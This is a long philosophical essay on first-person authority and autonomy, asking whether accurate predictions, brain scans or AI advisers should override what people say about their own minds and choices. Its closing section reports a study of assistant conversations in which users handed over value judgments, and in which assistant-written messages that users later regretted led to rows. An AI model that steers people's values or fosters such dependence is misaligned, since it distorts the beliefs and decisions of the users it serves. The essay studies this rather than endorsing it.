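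Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such a verdict. Renée Jorgensen, who writes about predictions of crime, thinks the right to be "treated as an individual" is a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. It allows statistical prediction, but only from facts that citizens can anticipate will count and can avoid through their intentional actions. This protection makes sense for police and courts, which can lock people up. It is less clear why a man's sister would owe it to him when she is only forming an opinion about whether he is in love.

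Doyle explains the case of self-knowledge through agentialism, the view that people have a special relation to their beliefs and intentions because these are in some sense things they do. Moran's account is the best-known version. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes beliefs and intentions as "active states of normative commitment". If that is right, when an algorithm is used to determine what a woman intends, she can still settle that question herself, and she can reasonably object to being treated as if it were already closed.

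In this respect she has a better complaint than the spectator, because nothing he decides in court can change whether he paid. But the comparison has two weaknesses. One is that agentialism covers only attitudes that depend on a person's judgment. It may protect "I intend to leave him", but it does little for "I'm not in love with him any more", because people don't normally fall out of love by concluding that they should.

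The other weakness is that some of an algorithm's evidence is about the individual, unlike the evidence about the rodeo. The program used the man's own messages, which is closer to showing the court a film of this spectator climbing the fence, and most people accept verdicts based on films. If it had relied only on a statistic that most recently divorced men of 45 still love their ex-wives, he could fairly reply that he might be an exception. That reply becomes weaker as an adviser's evidence becomes more personal.

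The program still may not give his sister the explanation of his mistake that Doyle requires. She wouldn't have to state the explanation, and it could be false, as long as she had good evidence for it. In the experiment with faces, the experimenters could easily meet this standard because they had swapped the photographs themselves. A probability of 94% doesn't explain why he would be mistaken. If the program also showed that the man rereads his ex-wife's messages every night and writes furiously about anyone she dates, his sister could begin to see why he might not want to admit that he loves her.

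But an explanation does not always seem necessary. If a program had contradicted people about their feelings 10,000 times, and nearly all of them had later admitted it was right, his sister would be stubborn to dismiss its next report just because she couldn't say how her brother had gone wrong. A good enough track record should at least make her doubt him, even if she would need an explanation to understand his mistake or help him see it.

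### Could a machine be an authority on someone's mind?

Doyle returned to the subject in *Might Technology Undermine First-Person Authority?*, published in *Erkenntnis*. Ning Fan replied in the same journal with *Why AI Is Not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds* (2025), and Doyle answered with *Don't Take Their Word for It*.

Whether Fan's conclusion is right depends partly on how much an epistemic authority has to understand. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) opposes the idea that people are obliged to rely on an AI system because it predicts accurately. It argues that expertise requires a relation to understanding, which accurate prediction doesn't supply. By contrast, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI system could be a source of epistemic authority and trust whether or not it is an expert. They also think something could be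 both a scientific instrument and an expert.

AI could give people strong evidence against an avowal without being an authority on anyone's mind, so denying that it is an authority wouldn't protect the avowal. A thermometer isn't an expert on fevers, but a mother is right to trust its reading over the word of a child who insists he isn't ill so that he can go to a party.

It does matter how accurate the machine is compared with the person. Suppose people are right 95% of the time about whether they are in pain, a brain scan is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the scan and the patient will disagree in 140, and the patient will be right in 95 of those. A doctor who sided with the scan in those cases would usually be wrong, despite its 90% accuracy. If the scan were right 99% of the time, they would disagree in only about 59 cases, and the scan would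 be right in about 50 of them.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish these figures. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, scientists can use a brain scan to identify pain only because they have already matched scans with what people say they feel. A scan might still be used to correct such reports, even though it depends on them. The first thermometers also had to agree roughly with what felt hot and cold, and people now trust them over their own skin. But people came to trust thermometers because the instruments agreed with each other and fitted into a theory of heat, and there isn't yet a comparable theory of pain. Even careful researchers can disagree about how much to trust introspection. After the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel jointly studied one person's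 reports of her experience, Hurlburt was still optimistic about such reports and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

*Brainreading of Perceptual Experiences* considers someone who reports seeing a pink elephant. Traditionally, nobody could deny that she was having that experience, even if there was no elephant, but a scientist using brain scans may one day know what she is seeing as well as she does, or better. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data* warns that errors compound when someone infers a mental state from present brain activity and then predicts future behaviour from that state. If each step is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right only 64% of the time. The article also discusses epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in her capacity as a knower, for example by giving her word less credit than it deserves. This may already happen to patients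 with chronic pain whose scans look normal.

If the scans did become good enough, first-person authority might still survive, provided it never depended on the speaker being the most reliable source. Doyle has a paper in progress called *First-Person Authority Is Not Epistemic Authority*. Under his earlier definition, people would have first-person authority whenever they spoke their minds, even if they were irrational so often that listeners were regularly entitled to set aside the presumption that what they said was true. That is consistent, but an entitlement to be believed isn't worth much if other people nearly always have a good reason not to believe you. If first-person authority would still be valuable in that case, its value must come from something other than the presumption of truth.

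### Giving one's word

Räikkä (2020), in *On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging*, asks what limits brain imaging would have even without technical problems. One possible limit is that a scan could reveal what someone believes but wouldn't amount to her giving her word for it.

Suppose money has gone missing from an office. A scan shows that Anna, who works there, believes Martin took it. Her manager now knows what she thinks, and if she was in the room at the time, he also has some reason to suspect Martin. But Anna hasn't accused anyone. If Martin turns out to be innocent, she won't have slandered him or misled the manager. She may have kept quiet because she wasn't sure enough to accuse him.

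Moran developed the underlying idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). A speaker who tells someone something assures him that it is true and accepts responsibility if it isn't. Her listener can then believe *her*, which is different from treating her words as evidence of her state of mind. He can also ask her how she knows, and resent her if she lied.

American law uses a similar distinction. The Fifth Amendment protects suspects from having to testify against themselves, but it doesn't stop the police from taking their blood. According to *A Modest Defense of Mind Reading*, the Supreme Court counts evidence as testimonial only if it involves a "communicative act" by the suspect. The article argues that the amendment would therefore allow at least some mind-reading devices, because they wouldn't require the suspect to communicate anything. So the argument from giving one's word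 doesn't protect people from being scanned, and it may even remove the objection that a scan forces them to testify.

It also doesn't show that a person's word is always worth having. A security officer who wants to know whether a passenger intends to blow up a plane would rather have a reliable scan than a sincere assurance. But an employer who has offered a woman a job needs her to accept it. A forecast that she will accept, however accurate, isn't an acceptance, and if she then goes elsewhere, she hasn't broken a commitment to him. Someone who wants a promise, an apology or a public stand on a controversial question also needs it from the person herself, because he wants to be able to hold her to it and a prediction doesn't let him do that.

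This helps with Ralph, the professor who denies, sincerely or not, that he is sexist. When his colleagues choose who sits on hiring committees, they should go by how he treats women. But he has still committed himself to what he said, so they can ask him why, if he believes it, there are no women on his shortlist. If they treated his statement only as a symptom of self-deception, they would have no reason to ask. The question might do some good, since he would have to change the shortlist, defend it, or take back what he said.

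Some statements people make about their own minds, once shown to be false, leave no commitment worth holding them to. If Ralph's conclusions have never affected how he treats women, his colleagues may reasonably stop asking for them. But if, as McGeer thinks, people keep their standing to speak for themselves by living up to what they say, losing it would take a long record of failures, whereas one good piece of evidence can be enough to show that a particular statement is false.

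The woman who says she wants the job in London is in a much better position than Ralph. Her adviser may have strong evidence that she is really trying to please her father. If he tells her, she may realise he is right and take back what she said. Or she may agree that she wants to please her father and say that this is partly why she wants the job. She hasn't refuted his evidence, but she has told him that she accepts this as a reason for wanting the job, and he can then argue with her about whether it is a good one.

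This sort of reply is weaker for sensations. A patient who says "My tooth hurts" commits herself to very little beyond the truth of that statement. If a scan ever became better than patients at detecting pain, her dentist would have less reason to take her word over the scan, though he would still have to ask whether she wanted the tooth out.

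## Does making a choice settle who a person is and what they want?

Moran thinks people settle many of their particular beliefs and intentions by making up their minds. Philosophers who believe in self-constitution extend this idea to what a person is like and what matters to her.

This would limit what an adviser can know. If neither of two careers is right for a woman until she commits to it, he might know every fact about her talents and tastes and still be unable to say which is right for her.

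### Acting on a principle

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the most ambitious version of the idea that making a choice settles who a person is. In a review of her book *Self-Constitution*, Chappell (2010) quotes her claim that whenever you choose an action, "you are deciding who to be".

Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. A frightened giraffe just runs, but a frightened woman can notice that she wants to run and ask whether she should. She can't settle that question by appealing to her fear, because she is asking whether to act on it. She needs a principle, which for Korsgaard is a rule for acting in any situation of that kind.

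Suppose the woman also wants to stay and help a friend, and she has a principle that favours staying. If she saw the principle as just another force inside her, she would only be watching it determine which desire prevailed. Korsgaard argues that she has to identify with the principle to regard staying as something she did. Someone who identified with each impulse as it arose would be "a mere heap" of impulses rather than an agent.

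Korsgaard borrows a comparison between people and cities from Plato. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her book, Michael Garnett illustrates it with Canada. A Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because the constitution gives her that role. Similarly, an action is a person's own if it comes from her as a whole. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts this with a view she attributes to David Hume, that reason and passion struggle for control.

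Self-constitution in this sense involves maintaining who one is as much as creating it. An accountant who turns down her tenth bribe was already honest, and by refusing she keeps herself honest. Self-constitution also extends over time. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people have practical rather than metaphysical reasons to regard their future selves as the same agent. Someone who starts seven years of medical training, for example, has to count on their future self to finish it.

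Garnett doubts that identifying with a principle solves the problem. A woman can step back from a principle just as she can from a desire, and see it as one more force in her, perhaps something her mother drilled into her. He also thinks Korsgaard never makes clear what kind of unity a good principle gives. In one of her examples, a student named Jeremy sits down to study, goes for a walk to clear his head, stops for a book, and is then talked into a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the book or the beer and can't study. Korsgaard thinks his impulses undercut each other. But Jeremy has a principle, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time, and he never breaks it. A man with much firmer principles could have had the same evening if the book was a rare present for his father and he was in love with the friend who invited him for a beer.

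### Siding with a desire

Harry Frankfurt's account relies less on principles. Frankfurt (2005) thinks people can take themselves seriously because they can step back from the flow of their consciousness and monitor it. For example, a smoker who craves a cigarette may also want the craving not to move her to smoke. Frankfurt calls this a "second-order volition", a desire about which desire should move her to act. If she wholeheartedly has this volition, she identifies with her wish to stop and not with the craving.

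An adviser who measured a smoker's cravings could be right that she wants a cigarette, while she is also right that she doesn't want to smoke, because she is telling him which of her desires she endorses.

But it isn't obvious why her second-order desire should count as what she really wants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, oppression or manipulation can distort people's judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves. If she has to endorse her second-order desire through a third-order one, she has to endorse that one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a "decisive commitment" stops the regress. Gary Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt later admitted his account had been "terribly obscure".

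Frankfurt's later account compares identifying with a desire to checking a sum. A person who has added up the figures several times reasonably concludes that further checks would give the same answer. *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, objects that the comparison doesn't fit a woman torn between two desires, because she may have no answer to check, whereas a sum has one before anyone works it out. In her case, Frankfurt seems to think she decides to embrace one of the desires.

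A decision to care more about something can fail. A doctor who finds evenings with his children a chore may decide to care more about those evenings and still find them a chore six months later. His decision settled what he is trying to become, but his family can see how much he has changed.

Frankfurt describes a mother who decides that she should give up her child for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she sides with her desire to keep the child. Garnett uses the case against Korsgaard, since the mother seems to act without following any general principle. The case also challenges the idea that people's choices make them who they are, because she seems to have discovered something about herself that her earlier decision couldn't change and that a close friend might have known all along.

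### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang's version applies where reasons don't settle what to do. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Suppose Clare has a place on a law course and another on a teacher-training course. Law would suit her love of argument, while teaching would suit her patience and leave her more time for music. If the two careers were equally good for her, an extra £500 a year in law would decide it, just as a small discount decides between two identical loaves. But Clare would probably still be torn. This suggests that the careers aren't equally good, even if neither is better.

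Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, argues that people can make a consideration into a reason by an act of will. She uses this to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or take up scuba diving. She doesn't think passive facts about their psychology, or how the world has affected them, plausibly explain the difference. For example, if Clare commits herself to teaching, the time it leaves for music may become a reason for her in a way it wasn't before, and she may then have most reason to teach.

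Chang gives a more familiar example, about relationships, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*. Harry is $50 short of a Broadway ticket. You may have a reason to give him the money if he is your lover, but probably not if he is a stranger in the queue. A promise gives you a reason because of an existing rule that people should keep their promises, but Chang thinks committing yourself to a lover can create a reason without such a rule. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also denies that a commitment is just a kind of decision or choice. Clare could therefore accept the law place without committing herself to law, as people often do when they take a job for the time being.

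Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that it seems mysterious how anyone could create a reason by willing it. A simpler explanation is that commitments change people's circumstances. After three years of law, Clare will have friends there, a salary and a good knowledge of contracts, which are all ordinary reasons to stay. But she would have the same reasons if her father had enrolled her against her will. If Chang is right, Clare's own commitment adds a reason that he couldn't have given her. If the simpler explanation is enough, it matters much less who made the choice.

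### A 92% chance of law

Suppose an adviser who has studied Clare's past decisions tells her there is a 92% chance she will choose law. If he is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 people who get this forecast from him will choose as he predicts.

The forecast is useful to other people. Her parents can start saving for the fees, and the teacher-training college has reason to keep a waiting list. But Clare can't learn from it what is good about law. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026), like Moran, separates the question of whether I will do something from the question of whether to do it, and the forecast answers only the first.

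Clare's freedom doesn't depend on the remaining 8%. Hieronymi thinks people can be certain what they will decide and still have to decide it. In her example, a woman's best friend confidently predicts that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes the prediction, but she hasn't decided, because she hasn't yet come to see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she gradually comes to see them that way, she doesn't have to forget the prediction, and may just think that her friend knows her very well.

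Hieronymi compares this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever the patient does. There is no point in the patient trying to decide the outcome, even though it is uncertain. Clare's future is nearly certain only because she will probably decide on law. If she waited for the 92% prediction to come true by itself, she would miss the deadline for both courses.

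The adviser's evidence may still help her decide, depending on what it is. He may have noticed that she always talks about legal cases with more excitement than about children, in which case she may be less torn than she thought. But if he bases his forecast mostly on her always having chosen whatever impressed her parents, she might reasonably become suspicious of her leaning towards law.

Telling her the forecast may also change the odds. Suppose that a tenth of those who would have chosen law switch to teaching out of stubbornness if they hear a figure of 90% or more. If the adviser announces 92%, only about 83% will choose law. But if he announces 83%, nobody switches and 92% choose it, so neither announcement is accurate. He can avoid this by keeping his forecast to himself, but then she can't learn from it.

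If the adviser enrolled her in law without asking, he would probably have picked the course she was going to choose. But she wouldn't have chosen it, and the 92% chance that he was right wouldn't make it partly her choice. She might later commit herself to law anyway, as people sometimes do with careers their parents picked, but he couldn't make that commitment for her.

### Resolving to do what one will probably fail to do

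Someone trying to stop smoking is in a harder position than Clare, whose prediction and wishes don't conflict. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) quotes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as saying that most ex-smokers try several times to quit, "often as many as 8 to 10 times", before they succeed. Someone who quits for good on the ninth attempt has succeeded in 11% of her attempts. The overall success rate may differ, because some ex-smokers need fewer attempts and the quoted figure leaves out everyone who never quits. Still, a smoker with no special advantages should expect that any one attempt will probably fail.

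Suppose a smoker decides to quit, throws away her cigarettes and tells her family that she won't smoke any more. If she believes what she tells them, she seems to be ignoring the evidence of how often people fail to quit. If she doesn't believe it, Marušić thinks her decision isn't serious. He sees a similar problem with wedding vows, because couples know the divorce rate and have no evidence that they are exceptional. He doesn't think they can avoid the problem by promising only to try.

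His solution, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), is that if a smoker has good enough reasons to quit, she may believe that she will. When something is up to her, she can settle what will happen by considering what is worth doing, while her doctor has to go by the statistics.

Marušić and Schwenkler give the example of a marathon in *Agency and Evidence*. A woman has an 80% chance of getting a starting place in a lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. She can decide to run if she gets a place, but it would make no sense to decide to run if she runs. She can also make an exception for a sprained ankle, because that would be a reason not to run, but she shouldn't make one for wanting a lie-in on the day, because that wouldn't be a reason.

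An obvious objection is that this is wishful thinking, since the smoker believes she will quit because it would be good if she did. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that beliefs about what is up to her don't have to meet the usual standard of evidence. But nearly everyone who failed to quit also thought it was up to them, and their failures are evidence that a decision often isn't enough. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, defends believing whatever would be best if true, but only where the belief determines whether it is true. The smoker's belief may help her quit, but it doesn't guarantee that she will.

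Marušić and Schwenkler accept that evidence of likely failure can prevent someone from knowing that she will succeed. Suppose the smoker's sister has asthma and will move in only if the flat stays free of smoke. If the smoker says, "Don't worry, I've quit," she may be sincere, but her sister would be unwise to give up her own flat. The smoker should probably warn her sister that she may start smoking again.

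In *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015), Marušić says that people who expect temptation should make smart choices to avoid it, without predicting or planning for failure. But making those choices is hard to separate from predicting failure. A smoker who thinks quitting will be difficult but is sure she will manage has little reason to pay for a clinic, because the best reason to pay is that she will probably fail without it. Hieronymi therefore allows people to use evidence of their own weakness both to predict what they will do and to plan around it.

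It seems more plausible that the smoker can resolve to quit without believing that she will. Marušić rejects this because he thinks "I've decided to quit, but it is likely that I'll fail" shows a lack of seriousness. But if she says it on her way to the clinic, having thrown away her cigarettes, she seems serious. The evidence shows only that the attempt will probably fail, and a small chance of avoiding lung cancer may be worth a lot of effort.

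She can also misuse the evidence. White's *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists he is only making a prediction. Hieronymi discusses another of White's examples, in which a man who doubts he will keep to his diet concludes that he may as well eat the pizza now. White thinks people shouldn't use their expected failings to get benefits they would have to give up if they were stronger.

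### Predictable and trivial choices

Predictability is a weak objection to Korsgaard. A person with firm principles is easier to predict than Jeremy, so the people who constitute themselves best will often be the easiest for advisers to predict.

Predictability is more of a problem for Chang. If the adviser can predict Clare's choice from her upbringing and past decisions, those facts may explain it, and Chang doubted that such facts explain why people have reason to pursue different careers. Chang could reply that even a predictable act of will can create a reason, and Hieronymi's examples support this. But Clare's commitment would then look more like a result of who she already was than something that made her who she is.

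Most choices don't seem to make anyone who they are. Chappell asks whether a life of constant self-unification leaves any time to be frivolous. A vegetarian who orders the mushroom risotto already knows she doesn't eat meat, and her husband could order it for her. Korsgaard can say that the vegetarian is maintaining her identity as a vegetarian, but this gives her husband very little reason to let her order for herself.

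The argument from self-constitution therefore gives more protection to large commitments than to everyday choices. It applies best to decisions about careers, marriage or religion, especially when a person's existing preferences don't settle them. Mistakes in those decisions can also harm her most, so a well-informed adviser may be especially keen to decide for her.

### Why care about being an agent?

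Someone might also ask why it matters whether a person constitutes herself. Korsgaard answers that people have no alternative, since even choosing not to act is an action. Anyone who acts is already trying to be an agent, just as anyone building a house is already trying to build something that gives shelter.

David Enoch made the best-known objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). The rule that a bishop can't move sideways matters only to someone who has a reason to play chess, and anyone else could play a slightly different game. Similarly, Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but doesn't meet the standards that define one. If someone told Jeremy that he was failing as an agent, he might reply that he was happy being a shmagent. In "Shmagency Revisited", Enoch argues that unless there is an independent reason to be an agent, the standards built into action could be as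 arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

Hille Paakkunainen replies in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. That seems possible, since parents have reasons to look after their children even if they had no particular reason to become parents. But her reply doesn't show that agency does give people the reasons Korsgaard describes.

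Clare may not need an answer to Enoch, because she may simply care about having a career that she has made her own, as most people do to some extent. But if so, that is only one of the things she cares about, and she could reasonably give up some of it for a higher salary or a quieter life.

### Why others should let her choose

Even if Korsgaard is right that Clare makes herself who she is by choosing, it doesn't follow that other people must let her choose. Korsgaard sees a version of this problem. If two people want the same object, each might think he has a reason to shoot the other and accept that the other has the same reason to shoot him, so they are at war even though they agree about the reasons. Similarly, an adviser could accept that Clare has an excellent reason to make her own decision without thinking that he has any reason to let her.

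Korsgaard tries to close this gap by arguing that reasons are "public", meaning that one person's reasons can have force for others. She uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who plans to give his inheritance to the peasants but expects to become conservative by the time he receives it. He signs a contract to give the land away and makes his wife promise never to release him from it, even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles. She argues that to be one agent over time, he has to let his reasons count across different stages of his life, and that this requires treating them as public.

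Garnett isn't convinced. The nobleman could think that every nobleman has a reason to give his land to his own serfs. He could then condemn his older self for keeping it without thinking that anyone else's reasons have force for him. Even a thoroughly unified person might bind her future self if she had good evidence that she would become cruel.

A more direct Kantian argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, starts from the respect people owe themselves because they can govern their own actions. This capacity doesn't depend on anything peculiar to one person, so each person owes the same respect to everyone else who has it.

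Even if that is right, an adviser might think he was respecting Clare's capacity to choose by protecting it. The smoker's sister could hide the cigarettes so that the smoker lives to make many more choices. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that certain decisions belong to the person whose life they concern, so others may not take them over even to preserve or improve her ability to choose. A right to decide could provide that premise, but the claim that a person makes herself by choosing doesn't, because overruling one choice rarely stops her from making others. If Clare's father forced her to study law, she could still decide what sort of lawyer to be, or leave at thirty to teach.

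## Is it good to run one's own life even when one runs it badly?

If Clare's father forced her into law because he knew it would suit her slightly better than teaching, she might end up with the better career. Many philosophers think she would still have lost something, because making such decisions for oneself is part of a good life. If so, anyone who cares how well Clare's life goes, including her father, has a reason to let her choose, even if they know she will choose the worse career.

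Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, supports this with examples of people who seem to be missing something. One stumbles into a career and never chooses it or later embraces it. Another lives in the only place that was ever open to him. A cult member follows the leader's detailed rules exactly and never questions them. These lives may have a lot of good in them, but Enoch thinks these people play a passive part in their own lives.

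In this argument, autonomy is a good that a life can contain more or less of, rather than a capacity or a right. Enoch divides it into two goods. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own deep commitments determine it, whoever makes the decision. The two usually go together, but they would not if the smoker's sister hid the cigarettes. The smoker's life would then fit her own commitments better, but she would no longer have the last word on whether she smokes. A well-informed adviser can often offer people more non-alienation than they would achieve by themselves, so the case against him has to rest mainly on sovereignty.

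### Mill on individuality

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being", Mill argues that judgment, like a muscle, gets stronger only with use. He says that someone who adopts a plan of life because everyone around him has done so needs no ability except an ape's talent for imitation. He also compares lives to shoes, which fit only if they are made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

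Both points depend on accuracy. An adviser who knows Clare well enough can tell what suits her. If choosing strengthens her judgment as exercise strengthens a muscle, she has a reason to practise so that she chooses better later. But this reason is weaker for an old man choosing his last home, and practice can be supervised, as when a driving instructor lets a learner drive while keeping a foot near the brake.

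Mill has another argument that doesn't depend on results. He concedes that someone might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgment, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. Even if automatons in human form could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, Mill thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. He concludes that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself.

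This is closer to an appeal than a proof, and someone content to follow custom may not find it persuasive. It also leaves a gap, because Clare could use her judgment thoroughly and her father could still overrule her. The best reply is probably that few people would keep thinking hard about decisions they expected someone else to make.

### Being part author of a life

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains the best-known modern version of the idea. It describes the autonomous person as part author of his own life. Raz says "part" because nobody chooses their parents or when they are born, and luck and other people shape every life.

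Raz's three conditions for autonomy are the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the second with two imaginary people. A man is trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, and he can decide only when to eat or sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so she can think only about escaping it. Neither has much chance to make a life of their own, because the man's decisions are all trivial and nearly all of the woman's are matters of life and death.

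An adviser can damage a person's authorship of her own life without giving an order. If he hides the teacher-training course from Clare, he has manipulated her, even if she then happily chooses law. Telling her truthfully that most teachers leave within ten years, by contrast, gives her more information to use in deciding.

Raz thought people in modern industrial societies could hardly live well without autonomy, because those societies organise work, marriage and housing around individual choice. He later granted, in reply to critics, that people could have worthwhile lives in other societies, even where custom settled their careers and parents arranged their marriages. This makes his claim more believable, but it also means running one's own life isn't part of every good life.

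### Does a good thing help someone who doesn't value it?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote *Paternalism*) went further in his lectures *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990). He contrasted two views of whether a good thing improves the life of someone who doesn't value it. On the additive view, it does, though it would improve her life more if she endorsed it. On the constitutive view, which he defended, it doesn't improve her life at all unless she endorses it. For example, a misanthrope gets little from other people's love if he thinks it worthless.

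If Dworkin is right, forcing an atheist to pray can't make his life better unless he comes to endorse praying, however good prayer is. Dworkin let the endorsement come later, so parents who make a child practise the piano may have improved her life if she is glad of it as an adult. But the endorsement has to be genuine, so gratitude produced by brainwashing doesn't count.

The claim that something is good for a person only if they value it seems too strong to cover every kind of good. Antibiotics help a man who says he does not care whether he lives. A nurse may believe that she wasted thirty years on the wards because she never became a pianist, and her friends may reasonably think she is wrong about her own life. The claim is more convincing about friendship, faith or a vocation, since valuing these is a large part of having them.

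Dworkin's claim is also awkward for anyone defending authorship, because people can endorse what they did not choose. A woman can wholeheartedly endorse a marriage her parents arranged. The claim would rule out an adviser's imposing a career that Clare will never come to value, but not one that he correctly predicts she will.

Still, the claim implies that interfering with someone's choice can leave them worse off even when the person interfering is right about which option is better. Suppose law would be worth 100 to Clare if she chose it, and teaching 80. If her father forces her into law and she resents it, it may be worth only 70 to her, less than teaching would have been.

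### Three reasons for wanting a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three reasons why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. One is that choosing gets them what they like. A man orders his own dinner because his choice is a good predictor of what he will enjoy. In a restaurant where he recognises nothing on the menu, he may do better to let a friend order.

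People also want to express themselves through some of their choices. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because it is supposed to show what he feels about her. He would also rather pick the pictures for his walls and write his own lectures, though he admits that an art expert or a talented graduate student might do better. A better-informed adviser can't simply take over, because a present the adviser picked would express something else. A present can also reflect the giver in an unflattering way. If a man buys his vegetarian wife a leather handbag, the present still reflects him, and she may wish he had asked for help.

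Scanlon's remaining reason is that taking a decision away from one adult, when others normally make it for themselves, marks her as incompetent or inferior. She can object to this even if she would have chosen badly, so the reason doesn't depend on her accuracy. How strong it is depends on custom, though. People don't feel demeaned by letting a satnav pick the route, and where parents arrange everyone's marriage, an arranged marriage doesn't single anyone out. If most people came to let an adviser choose their careers, Clare would have less reason to feel insulted when an adviser chose hers.

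### Putting a price on control

Economists have tried to separate the wish to decide from the wish for good results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) put people in pairs to run a project. Whoever held control chose the project and how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. One member of each pair began with control and stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for her to hand it over. At that minimum, she should have been equally happy to keep control or give it up.

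Each of those outcomes amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later asked her to value the same two gambles with no decision attached. If she had cared only about money, she would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the gamble they would have got by handing over control about 17% more highly than the other, which suggests that they had demanded that much extra to give up control.

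A project with a partner also involves power over someone else. Participants in the quiz experiment by Owens and colleagues had no such power, since they only chose whose answer to bet on. They first looked at each question for 15 seconds and estimated their own or their partner's chance of getting it right. They then chose between pairs of $20 bets, seeing only their own estimates. According to the 2012 working paper, the average participant valued control at between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet, which is where the figure of 8% to 15% of expected earnings comes from.

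Participants generally accepted worse odds to keep control only when the difference was small. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% expected from their own estimates. When the gap was more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. The woman who needed her choice to be worth 0.59*L* faced a gap of about 59 points.

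*Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) went furthest in removing practical reasons to choose. In an online experiment, 1,395 people made a series of choices between lotteries, which the researchers used to find two that each person liked equally. They then measured how much each person would pay to choose between the two instead of letting a stranger choose. Although nothing seemed to be at stake, 54.4% would pay something, 18.8% would pay nothing, and 26.5% preferred the stranger to choose. On average, choosing accounted for 4% to 5% of the decision's value.

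This is surprising, because people can express hardly anything by choosing between two equally attractive lotteries. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, studied people's motives in France and Japan and found that they wanted to rely on themselves. Wanting power, or independence from others, made no significant difference. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites related findings that people refused to use algorithms that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly adjust the result. If a small adjustment is enough, an adviser might give people much of what they want from control with little loss of accuracy.

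People might pay for control out of vanity, just as they pay to have their fortunes told, so none of this shows that control is good for them. But Owens and colleagues draw a distinction that matters to an adviser, between losing money by overestimating oneself, which is clearly a mistake, and knowingly giving up money to stay in control, which much less clearly leaves a person worse off.

### Handing judgments to an assistant

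People also give up control voluntarily, including to AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, it looked for users who handed over their value judgments, for instance by asking whether they were good people or whether to leave a partner.

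They rated 7,883 conversations, about one in 190, as moderate or severe in this respect. Severe cases, such as a user who trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance, were fewer than one in 1,000. But the problem was concentrated where authorship seems to matter most. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

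In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which users handed over value judgments received a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had made judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their values. This second result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified those conversations by users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly.

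Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the assistant had written, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". They may have been complaining about the results, since many of the messages caused rows or break-ups. But their words also fit Scanlon's point about expression, because a message to someone you love is supposed to come from you.

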